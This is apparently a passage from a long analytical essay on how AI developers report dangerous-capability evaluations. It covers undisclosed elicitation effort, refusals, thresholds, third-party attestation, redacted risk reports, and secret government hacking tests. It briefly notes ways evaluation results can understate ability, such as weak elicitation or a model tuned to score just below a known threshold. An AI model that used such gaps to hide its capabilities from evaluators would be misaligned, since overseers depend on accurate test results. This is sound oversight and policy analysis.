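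Omitting the human comparison doesn't change the score, but it prevents readers from checking the threshold. An evaluator who sets the threshold at 50% presumably believes that specialists score at least that high. If specialists actually score about 20%, the threshold is too high, and a model that also scores about 20% is performing like a specialist.

The effect of the setup can't be calculated this way. A better setup would have to solve two and a half times as many tasks to raise the score from 20% to the 50% threshold. The best software scaffolds of late 2024 gave a relative gain of almost 40%, which would raise the score only to about 28%, but a biology database or extra training might add more. The setup may also have been broken.

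Chance matters least. For a score of 20% on 50 tasks, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 11% to 33%, which a reader can calculate from the number of tasks. If the evaluator had also left out that number, the reader couldn't tell this result from one task solved out of five, where the interval is about 4% to 62%.

### The ranking, and what would change it

For a low score on a private test with open-ended answers, this gives roughly the following order.

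| Missing detail | What it could do to the conclusion | Where else a reader might find it |
|---|---|---|
| Setup and elicitation effort | Raise the score by an amount nobody outside can limit | Almost nowhere |
| Refusals and active safeguards | Raise the score to anything up to 100% | Occasionally in an outside evaluator's report |
| Basis of the threshold, including human scores | Reverse the conclusion while the score stays the same | In the benchmark's own paper, if there is one |
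| Attempts and how they combine | Raise the score to 67% with five attempts | Almost nowhere |
| Grading errors | Double the score | Sometimes in a validation study of the same grader |
| Sample task | Show that the test measures the wrong skill | Partly in a good description of the tasks |
| Confidence interval | Add or subtract some points | In the reader's own calculation |
| Experts' names and employers | Very little | Not needed |

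The top two omissions are close in importance. Elicitation ranks first mainly because a reader who learns that the evaluator used a version of the model without safeguards can assume that there were few refusals, but would still know nothing about the quality of the prompts and tools.

Gaps also combine. In the example, neither 25 refusals nor a grader that misses half of the correct answers would alone raise the score to 50%. With both, the 10 credited answers would represent 20 correct ones out of only 25 tasks attempted, so the true score would be 80%. Even with 20 refusals and a grader that credits 70% of correct answers, the score would be about 48%, just below the threshold. A report with several medium-sized gaps can therefore be weaker than a report with one large gap.

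A determined sceptic could reject any claim that a model lacks a dangerous ability by assuming the worst about every gap in the report. To prevent this, the sceptic should have to state how many refusals and how much grading error it would take to hide the ability, so that others can judge whether those figures are realistic.

The ranking of these omissions depends heavily on the score. If the model had solved only one task out of 50, missing details about repeated attempts or grader errors would hardly matter. Five attempts could raise 2% to at most about 10%, and a grader would have to miss 24 out of 25 correct answers to hide a true score of 50%. But 48 refusals or a broken setup could still explain the result. The lower the score, the more an inability claim depends on the top two rows of the table. At 46%, almost any gap could be decisive, since even the confidence interval (33% to 60%)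 includes the threshold.

How much an omission weakens an outside judgment also depends on the threat model. Leaving out the number of attempts matters more for hacking, where results can be checked quickly, and less for slow laboratory work. Leaving out how the model's capabilities were elicited matters even more if the developer plans to release the model's weights.

How to interpret a refusal depends on the wording of the claim. "This model lacks the ability" is a different claim from "our product will not provide this help to the public." For the claim about the product, a refusal is a valid result, and the reader needs to know how well the safeguards hold.

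Leaving out a sample task matters more when the report doesn't explain the skill tested, the format and the difficulty. Without those details, as with Anthropic's 33 weapons questions, the reader can't tell what any score means, and a sample would help more than greater precision in any other result. When the report already describes the tasks well, one redacted question is a useful check but seldom reveals anything unexpected.

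An undisclosed conflict of interest is hard to rank against other omissions because nobody can calculate how the conflict affects a score. It can affect every judgment call in the test, including which tasks to drop and when to stop improving the setup. A reader who learns that an evaluator had a stake in a low score should treat every other omission as somewhat more serious.

### Why inability claims need more detail

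The ranking above applies to claims that a model can't do something, and much of it reverses for claims that a model can.

One success can be enough to show that a model has an ability, provided the task was relevant and the grading was sound. To show that a model lacks an ability, an evaluator has to argue that none of the methods a realistic attacker might use would get the model to do the task, including methods the evaluator never tried. A reader can't assess that argument without knowing which methods the evaluator did try.

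In the earlier version of the 50-task test, the model solved 31 tasks, or 62%, against a threshold of 40%, which supports a claim of ability. Missing elicitation details matter less for this claim, because weak elicitation could only mean that the true figure is higher than 62%. A lenient grader could inflate the score, but a grader that accepted every correct answer would also have to accept more than a third of the wrong ones to lift a true score of 40% to 62%. The reader most needs evidence that the successes were real: how often the grader accepts wrong answers, whether the model could have seen the tasks in training, and whether an agent found some shortcut. The number of attempts matters too, since one success in 200 may be of little use to a beginner.

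Luca Righetti, who helped compare the three reports, had discussed the same asymmetry in terms of test design in August 2024. *Dangerous capability tests should be harder* starts from a dispute over models that score in the top 1% of entrants to a biology olympiad. Some people take these scores as a sign that the models could soon help terrorists, while others reply that such tests measure only how well a model repeats what it has read. A harder test might give people three months and a large reward for completing a realistic task, with only some of them allowed to use AI.

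Easy tests, like easy stand-in tasks, are better at ruling an ability out than at proving it. In one of McCaslin and colleagues' invented examples, novices average 60% on a multiple-choice test. A model's score below 60% counts as strong evidence that it lacks expert-level skill, but a score of 60% or more counts only as some evidence that it has that skill, and leads to further testing. A developer that publishes a threshold should therefore state which of the two conclusions the threshold supports.

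What is safe to publish also depends on whether a paper claims that a model has a dangerous ability or that it lacks one. According to the Frontier Model Forum, some experts argue for more openness about inability claims because outside reviewers need the detail to check them, and because the results suggest there is little dangerous ability to expose. An attacker gains little by copying a setup that failed to get anything useful out of a model.

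Readers most need elicitation details when a developer claims that a model lacks a dangerous capability, and this is also when those details are least hazardous. When a developer reports that the capability is present, the details could show an attacker what works, and readers can mostly do without them. Much of the dispute over publishing elicitation methods would shrink if developers published more detail for claims of inability and less for claims of ability.

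Fully describing the test setup behind an inability claim can be risky for two reasons. First, the claim can be wrong, and then the developer has published the setup for a model that someone may soon learn to misuse. Second, developers now often claim that the same model has one level of a capability but lacks a higher one, a problem that has grown since the Forum's brief appeared in March 2025. According to the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI treated GPT-5.5 as having High capability in biology but placed it below the Critical level. A setup that failed to draw out Critical abilities may have been very good at drawing out High ones, so describing it in full is no longer harmless.

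### Thresholds and the results that would change a developer's mind

Developers have much less excuse for leaving out thresholds than for leaving out elicitation details. A report can usually state the threshold for each test, and how the results of several tests combine, without revealing anything hazardous.

McCaslin and colleagues give an invented example of such a statement. Before testing starts, a developer gives the British and American government institutes a list of five conditions and commits to assigning the model a higher risk level if at least three hold. One condition is that the model beats the average expert on two or more benchmarks. Another is that access to the model raises novices' results by at least 30 percentage points. The others concern how often testers get past the safeguards, how many of the company's internal threat scenarios become markedly worse, and whether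 more than half of an expert panel wants stronger safeguards.

With that list in the report, a reader can compare each condition with the results and see how close the model came to meeting it. Without the list, the developer can see a worrying score and then decide that a different test mattered more, and outsiders couldn't tell whether it had held that view before seeing the score.

Reed and colleagues found two partial versions of this practice in 2025. OpenAI used "indicative thresholds" internally. Anthropic published a threshold for each of its tests but didn't state how the separate results would add up to a different risk level. A reader could see which tests the model had passed but not how many more passes would have changed the conclusion.

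Reed and colleagues ask developers to state publicly, in advance, an indicative set of results that would signal a much higher risk than expected. Developers can object that risk assessment can't be reduced to a formula. Tests have flaws that come to light only when people look at the results, and a rigid rule might force a company to act on a score it has good reason to distrust. Reed and colleagues accept much of this, and their proposal leaves the developer free to change its mind as long as it does so publicly and explains why. That seems a fair answer to the objection, and the developer could do what they ask in a paragraph.

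The 2026 reports differ in whether they rely on thresholds set in advance. According to the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI based its decision on GPT-5.5 partly on thresholds it had set beforehand, and the model fell below them on the design and laboratory tests most relevant to the Critical level. Google DeepMind relied on experts' overall judgment for Gemini 3.1 Pro and concluded that the model gives accurate and actionable information but not "sufficiently complete and detailed instructions for critical stages". Unless the company defines what would be sufficient, outsiders can't tell which answer from the model would have changed that conclusion.

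Anthropic based its conclusion that Opus 4.7 could not help create novel weapons partly on experts' ratings of the model's ideas and partly on a comparison in which it did worse than Claude Mythos Preview. The comparison doesn't show how capable a model would have to be before Anthropic became worried.

A published threshold can still be a poor one, because a developer can set it so high that no model will cross it soon. The table therefore puts the threshold and the human scores in the same row.

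Charnock and colleagues suggest three levels of information that a company could give outside evaluators about its internal tests. Thresholds appear only at the highest level, in complete internal reports, alongside red-teaming transcripts. The transcripts belong at that level because they can contain hazardous material, but a company could share thresholds at the lowest level with little risk.

### What critics have said, and how developers answer

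Most critics of company reports have complained about the rows near the top of the table, though not always in the same order.

In 2024 Righetti examined OpenAI's claim that its model o1-preview could not meaningfully help novices make chemical or biological weapons. According to a summary of this critique on the blog Planned Obsolescence, the test results "don't clearly establish this". McCaslin and colleagues cite it along with two critiques from 2025, one by Adler and one by Bowen and colleagues. Both argued that readers often can't tell whether a low score reflects a weak model or weak elicitation. Bowen and colleagues also criticised developers that publish results only for models with safeguards switched on.

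The main complaint in AI Lab Watch's June 2025 post *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* is that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic usually don't explain why their models' results, which often look strong, indicate safety. The post adds that the companies draw out too little of their models' ability and share too little for outsiders to judge how bad that problem is.

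That order is the reverse of the one in the table, and o3 shows why. OpenAI wrote that its biology tests showed its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. *New website analyzing AI companies' model evals* notes that o3 did well on one of the four tests in the report and matched or clearly beat the experts on the other three. Better elicitation could only have made those results more alarming. The report lacked the reasoning that led from expert-level scores to the conclusion that the model had not yet crossed the threshold. When a developer calls a model safe despite a high score, the most serious omission is the basis for the threshold.

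The same post criticises Anthropic's claim that Claude 3.7 Sonnet could not complete software tasks that take a person two to eight hours. The score was low in this case, and the complaint is about elicitation. At least one of the tests seemed to understate the model's ability substantially. Both cases involve old models, but they show that the first question to ask about a score depends on whether it is high or low.

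Staufer, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Audit Cards*, provide some evidence that the most damaging gaps are also among the most common. They scored 20 evaluation reports from 2023 to 2025, by developers and outside organisations, on a scale from 0 to 2. The reports averaged 1.25 for describing what the evaluators tested and 1.15 for how they tested it. They averaged only 0.35 for access and resources, which includes whether safeguards were on and how much time and computing power the evaluators had. The lowest average, 0.15, was for how the evaluators were chosen and paid.

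These reports covered many kinds of test, including general ones, so the averages don't describe dangerous-capability evaluations in particular. Practice also varied within companies. The averages for four Google DeepMind documents ranged from 0.56 to 1.44, which suggests that the company knew how to write a fuller report but didn't always do so.

Critics in 2026 have focused on independence and thresholds. The Future of Life Institute's panel gave Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C+ each for risk assessment. Reviewers objected that almost no company gets a truly independent review of its tests, and that the thresholds in company safety policies are rarely quantitative, so the public cannot tell what evidence would trigger stronger safeguards.

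The index also states that no company ran trials with human participants for the flagship models it assessed, but its summary of the Gemini 3.1 Pro report lists preliminary results from an outside laboratory trial. The trial may have used other models, so the two statements could both be true. Readers can't decide how much the trial supports Google DeepMind's conclusion without knowing which models it used.

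Developers have published little in direct reply to these critiques. Reed and colleagues invited objections from all three companies and took them into account, but they don't report what the companies said in their main text. The Frontier Model Forum's brief is the closest thing to a common position, but it came out before most of the critiques.

The Forum's concern about information and attention hazards reasonably justifies some omissions, but not missing totals such as the number of refusals or attempts. The brief itself recommends publishing human scores, the limits of the study and enough of the analysis for readers to assess the results. A report that omits any of these falls short of the industry's own guidance as well as the critics'.

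Lack of time is probably a better explanation for many omissions. McCaslin and colleagues note that companies write these reports on aggressive commercial schedules, with different teams running different tests. People in a hurry forget to copy the expert scores from a benchmark's paper. But time pressure can also lead to weak elicitation, so a reader who suspects a report was rushed has some reason to doubt the test as well.

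Developers have also responded by dropping some of the claims that critics found weakest. Anthropic wrote in its report on Opus 4.7 that it is hard to be confident whether a model passes the threshold for helping to make known weapons, and it applied strong safeguards anyway. A company that assumes a model has the ability doesn't have to prove anything about elicitation at that level. Developers now make their inability claims about novel weapons and the Critical level, where the tests are newer and fewer experts could provide a human comparison.

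These critiques deal mainly with companies that publish enough to criticise. Reed and colleagues left out developers whose reports contained too little for a useful comparison, and the Future of Life Institute's panel gave DeepSeek, Mistral, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud an F for risk assessment, largely because there was so little to assess. A detailed report gives critics more to find fault with, so the number of published complaints about a company is a poor measure of how well it tests. A developer that publishes no tests leaves every row of the table empty, and the lack of published results is not evidence that its model is safe.

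## Outside confirmation of details that stay private

A developer that can't publish a detail can still show it to an outside person or organisation, who can then publish an attestation of what they saw and concluded. The attestation's value depends on who looked, what they saw and what terms they accepted, and published examples from 2025 and 2026 differ on all three.

### How an attestation works

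Under the standard by McCaslin and colleagues, a developer gets full marks for a detail it leaves out if an independent party, such as a government AI institute, attests to it. The standard flags the criteria most likely to need this, but a developer can do the same for any detail it reasonably believes should stay private. Evaluators stand to gain from this rule, and staff from two of them, METR and SecureBio, helped write the standard.

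The magicians' society could follow the rule in four steps. Its public report leaves out the explanations of the 60 tricks, the score for each trick and the specialised prompts.

1. The society lists each withheld item in its report and gives the reason. It can also publish a cryptographic hash of the withheld file, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, so that nobody can quietly replace the evidence later.
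2. It gives the file to a reviewer with the right expertise and no stake in the result. The reviewer needs a reliable way to keep secrets. METR (2026), for example, sorts non-public information into six confidentiality levels. For the most sensitive material, *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests that only part of the review team should read it, on the developer's premises and under a non-disclosure agreement.
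3. The reviewer compares the file with the public description, marks a sample of the answers again, tests the prompts and asks whether each item really had to be withheld.
4. The reviewer writes a statement. The society may point out any secrets in it but may not change the verdict. Both documents then come out together.

A statement that only confirms a review took place is nearly useless. The table, which is invented, compares vague answers with useful ones.

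| What a reader needs to know | Too vague | Useful |
|---|---|---|
| Which items the reviewer saw | "We reviewed the society's materials" | "We saw all 60 answers and the final prompts, but not the 13 earlier versions" |
| Who judged them | "Our experts" | "Two illusionists who had no part in the test, 40 hours in total, unpaid" |
| Whether the elicitation was adequate | "The setup was reasonable" | "We tried three other prompts on 20 tricks, and the best one added one correct answer" |
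| Whether the withheld part changes the conclusion | "We support the findings" | "The model does much better on stage illusions than the average suggests, but we would still put it below the threshold" |

The answer about elicitation is usually the most valuable, since outsiders have almost no other way to get that information. It also takes the most work, because the reviewer has to run the model as well as read a file.

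Some invented numbers show how much the quality of the review matters. Suppose 20% of claims that a model lacks an ability are wrong. A thorough reviewer objects to 70% of the wrong claims and, by mistake, to 10% of the right ones. If this reviewer raises no objection, the chance that the claim is wrong falls to

(0.20 × 0.30) / (0.20 × 0.30 + 0.80 × 0.90) ≈ 8%.

A superficial reviewer, who objects to only 10% of wrong claims and 2% of right ones, would lower the chance that an attested claim is wrong from 20% to 19%. Letting a developer choose among reviewers also makes the review less reliable. If the developer can consult three thorough reviewers, whose errors are independent, and publish only a favourable statement, the chance is about 14%. *Frontier AI Auditing* therefore calls for standard terms that stop companies from seeking out a lenient auditor.

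### What evaluators promise

The AI Evaluator Forum has a standard for the terms on which evaluators work, called AEF-1, or *Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*. SecureBio, a Forum member that helped develop the standard, explains how it meets the standard on access, conflicts of interest, control of the analysis, openness about methods and protection of sensitive information.

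SecureBio asks developers for a version of the model without safety filters or safety training, and says in its public report if its access was too limited for a proper assessment. It sometimes asks companies to cover its costs, but never accepts funding that depends on the results, and it discloses whether anyone paid. When publication is appropriate, it releases its own report or statement alongside the developer's, so the company can't quote its findings out of context.

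SecureBio bans redactions that hide unfavourable findings, but the ban is hard to apply because a developer could hide a bad score by calling it confidential business information. Someone has to decide whether a redaction protects confidential information or hides a bad result, and readers can't observe that decision. SecureBio partly makes up for this by promising to state whether redactions materially affect its conclusions, so readers at least learn when something important is missing.

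AEF-1 also requires evaluators to publish a policy for disclosing vulnerabilities they discover. Under its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, the non-profit evaluator Transluce generally tells the developer about a security vulnerability first, then tells the public within 60 days if the system is already in use. Transluce may withhold details that would mainly help attackers. The policy also makes an exception for binding agreements, including non-disclosure agreements that a developer may require in return for privileged access. A contract can therefore override an evaluator's policy, so readers of an attestation need to know what the contract allowed.

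### What Anthropic redacts and who checks it

METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports show how much those terms can vary, even between the same two organisations. They cover the reports' parts on sabotage, misalignment and the automation of AI research, not those on weapons, but they raise the same questions about redaction.

In its report on the sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic says it redacts text if publishing it would directly increase the risk of misuse, or would expose commercial secrets without enough public benefit to justify that. In the second case, Anthropic itself weighs its own interests against the public's. Readers may not even learn what a redaction is about. In another Anthropic risk report, one entry in the table of contents reads only "Appendix redacted".

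A reviewer can correct for this if the developer asks them to judge the redactions as well as the argument. Anthropic did so for its 2025 pilot report on sabotage, showing METR all the redacted text and asking whether the redactions were appropriate. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared both redacted and unredacted drafts, so METR could compare the public version with the original. METR (2026) also covered the redactions in its review of the Opus 4.6 report.

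The arrangement was looser for Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, which relied on non-public evidence, including internal tests of AI research ability and a staff survey about model use. METR had received some of this evidence through other projects, but it did not review whether Anthropic was right to withhold it. METR (2026) still concluded publicly in May that the report did not adequately support its claims, partly because the survey's sample size, coarse questions and framing made it weak evidence about the overall risk.

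A lack of redactions shows that the company did not censor the reviewers, but their review can still rest on little evidence. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, disclose that Anthropic had the right to veto or redact their review. It used neither power, and they changed none of their conclusions during the company's check. But they describe the review as relatively lightweight, and they based it solely on Anthropic's internal report.

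Few model reports would need more than one sentence to explain whether their redactions matter. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that, except where noted, no redacted information was important to METR's conclusions.

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report shows what can happen when nobody outside compares the public and private versions. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the public version described AI as speeding up the company's research significantly, but not yet by a factor of two. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly be above two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private version.

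METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. The words "we may be above two" seem unlikely to help a competitor build a better model. Whatever the reason, the public statement was more definite than the private one, and readers know this only because an outside evaluator read both.

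### METR's redacted assessment

On the same day in November, METR published its longer study of how far AI is accelerating Anthropic's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR embedded the equivalent of about two and a half full-time assessors at Anthropic for eleven weeks. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

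METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the earlier rate, though it would not have been surprised if the multiple were closer to 1.3 or 3. Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

METR was free to publish its highest-level conclusions about risk. It could also disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether METR's findings depended on that material. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly where the gaps are, although some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted removed.

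METR estimated that scores on Anthropic's version of a public index that combines many benchmarks had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave between 1.1 and 2.9. Including models from all developers gave 1.4. A reader who gives no weight to the hidden evidence therefore still has grounds to believe that progress sped up, but not to choose a factor of 2 over 1.4. METR suggests that the gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models.

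In Anthropic's reply to the House of Commons committee, White wrote that the company broadly agrees with METR's conclusions. This is some reassurance that METR did not misread the data. It isn't independent confirmation, because Anthropic supplied the data, and a company may not mind a finding that it is progressing quickly.

The cause of the speed-up is harder to judge from outside. METR guessed that AI accounts for most of it, perhaps about 80%, and called that judgment substantially uncertain. If the rate doubled and AI accounted for 80% of the increase, on the simplest reading Anthropic would have worked at 1.2 times its old rate without AI. If AI accounted for half of the increase, the figure would be 1.5. Readers can't tell from the published evidence which figure is closer.

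More access to facts would not settle every question. METR states that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain how to put it together. Brinsa notes that most, but not all, of the METR staff on the project endorsed the estimate of about two. Another competent team might have reached a different number from the same files.

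Attestations work best for facts that any competent reviewer would report the same way. A reviewer of a biology test can count the refusals, confirm that the evaluator spent 300 hours on elicitation and check that the threshold predates the score. Whether a model's ideas fall short of a rare expert's is a matter of judgment, so an attestation on that question adds one more opinion, which may be well informed but rests on reasons readers can't examine.

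Someone outside the company could examine the redacted details in private. Byrne (2026), the committee's chair, replied to White on the same day, 4 December, and asked for the unredacted report in confidence by 11 December. He accepted that commercially sensitive material might have to stay out of print, but argued that a company could still show it to a parliamentary committee. He has a good case against the stated reason for the redactions, because a committee does not build AI models. Anthropic could answer that every extra reader makes a leak more likely. That is a fair concern, but a secure reading room and a short list of readers would be a better first response than a refusal.

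### What the law requires

Companies mostly choose whether to seek outside confirmation and from whom. Ruberry (2026), in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, reported in September that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to a British AI safety institute for testing. Even a developer that respects every finding of the reviewers it invites can leave out the reviewer most likely to object.

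The law does little to change this. California's SB 53 requires developers to justify their redactions and keep the unredacted text. That preserves evidence for a later investigation, but the redaction rule does not require developers to show that text to a reviewer before releasing the model.

Developers that sign the European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI send their model reports to the EU's AI Office, so each full report has at least one outside reader. They publish a summary if it is needed to assess or reduce the risk, and may leave out material that would weaken safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. If the AI Office also published its view of whether each summary was fair, the public would have an outside check for little extra work.

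### Tests that only the government can see

The US government went much further than any company in keeping a test private. An executive order of June 2026 set up a classified assessment of models' hacking abilities. Developers take part voluntarily. If a participating developer's model crosses a classified threshold, the government asks for access to it for up to 30 days before the developer releases it to "trusted partners", such as firms that run critical infrastructure.

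The White House finished the framework for these tests by its 1 August deadline. Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, reported that officials would not disclose what the framework contains or when companies would start using it. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. The benchmarks and thresholds are classified. The framework itself is unclassified, but the White House has not published it.

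The non-profit Protect Democracy Project sued to obtain it under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the government in September. According to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, the administration later declined to produce key documents anyway, in a letter from the Office of the National Cyber Director.

Security is a reasonable argument for some of this secrecy. A list of hacking tasks could show attackers which abilities the government fears most, and perhaps which of its defences it considers weak. A developer that knew the tasks and the threshold could also train a model to score just below it.

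The argument for secrecy applies well to the tasks and fairly well to the thresholds, but not to the framework. The government classifies documents whose release would harm national security, and it did not classify the framework. There may be other legal grounds for withholding it, but the public could learn who runs the tests, what happens after a high score, and how a developer can appeal, all without seeing any of the tasks.

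Critics also object to the lack of any independent check. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) points out that the director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. If the standard is poor, nobody with the right expertise outside that process could notice. The Federation would keep the benchmarks classified but bring in federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as assessors. These centres already have secure facilities and do not depend on money from AI developers. Federal agencies would still make the final decision, and a separate public standard would define who qualifies as a trusted partner.

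This is a good answer to the security argument, because more people could review the details without anyone who lacks clearance seeing them. It would take time and money, as the Federation acknowledges. The research centres also depend on the government for their contracts, so they may be better at catching technical mistakes than at resisting political pressure. Unless they published at least a short attestation, outsiders would still have to trust an assessment they could not see.

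### Open evidence or confidential experts

Even when a confidential review is well run, the public has to trust the reviewer. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) thinks this requires too much trust when the risk is humanity losing control of AI. Cotra works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity. She argues that the science of that risk is immature and that companies' claims about it are too vague for anyone to verify, so outside investigators should produce new evidence and publish as much of it as possible. Readers would still have to trust that the investigators aren't lying, but could check their judgment for themselves.

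Cotra expects three benefits. Companies could learn enough about each other's safety work to copy it, which is difficult to do privately because of law and rivalry. Scientists outside the companies, who have less to gain from rapid progress, could help set standards. And the public could tell good evaluators from lenient ones.

*Frontier AI Auditing* notes that many details relevant to safety are legitimately confidential and that most readers could not interpret them anyway. It proposes that independent auditors read the private material and publish their conclusions, as they do for company accounts. Boards, executives and in some cases regulators would get the full report. The paper describes four levels of assurance and places the best current practice at the first. Auditors could rule out serious deception by the company only at the fourth level. Neither of the top two levels is feasible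 yet, so an attestation in 2026 still assumes that the developer did not hide the most damaging material.

The two positions conflict most directly over what competitors should learn. Cotra wants companies to understand each other's methods well enough to reproduce them, while Anthropic redacted METR's report to keep competitors from learning things that could speed them up. The two may have different material in mind, since monitoring a model for sabotage and training a stronger model require different methods. But when AI does much of the research, the same file can contain evidence about risk and about how to make progress. Cotra accepts that redactions to protect intellectual property will sometimes be necessary, and that METR withheld its own prompts and code from an earlier investigation.

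The case for confidential expert reviewers is stronger for weapons-related tests than for Cotra's subject. The tasks and answer keys are operational content, and no benefit to outside scientists would justify publishing them. The answers still have to be checked by a reviewer who will keep them secret.

Cotra's argument is stronger when applied to how a developer gets from results to a judgment of risk. That reasoning seldom contains hazardous instructions, and it is where experts are most likely to disagree. If a developer publishes its threshold, the number of refusals and its elicitation effort, outsiders can dispute its conclusion without seeing the tasks. If it gives this information only to an auditor, the public has to take the auditor's verdict on trust as well as the developer's.

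Auditors need checking too, and the two sides propose different ways to do it. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends an oversight body that could revoke auditors' accreditation. This would probably deter careless work, but it would add another institution whose judgments the public can't inspect. The other proposal, publishing the evidence, would let anyone check the auditors' work, but only where the evidence is safe to publish.

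When hidden evidence is open to interpretation, a developer could ask two or three reviewers to read it separately, and could commit in advance to publishing every verdict. That would cost more than a single review, and more people would have to keep the secret. But if the reviewers disagreed, readers would know that the evidence does not settle the question, which they might never learn from a single attestation.
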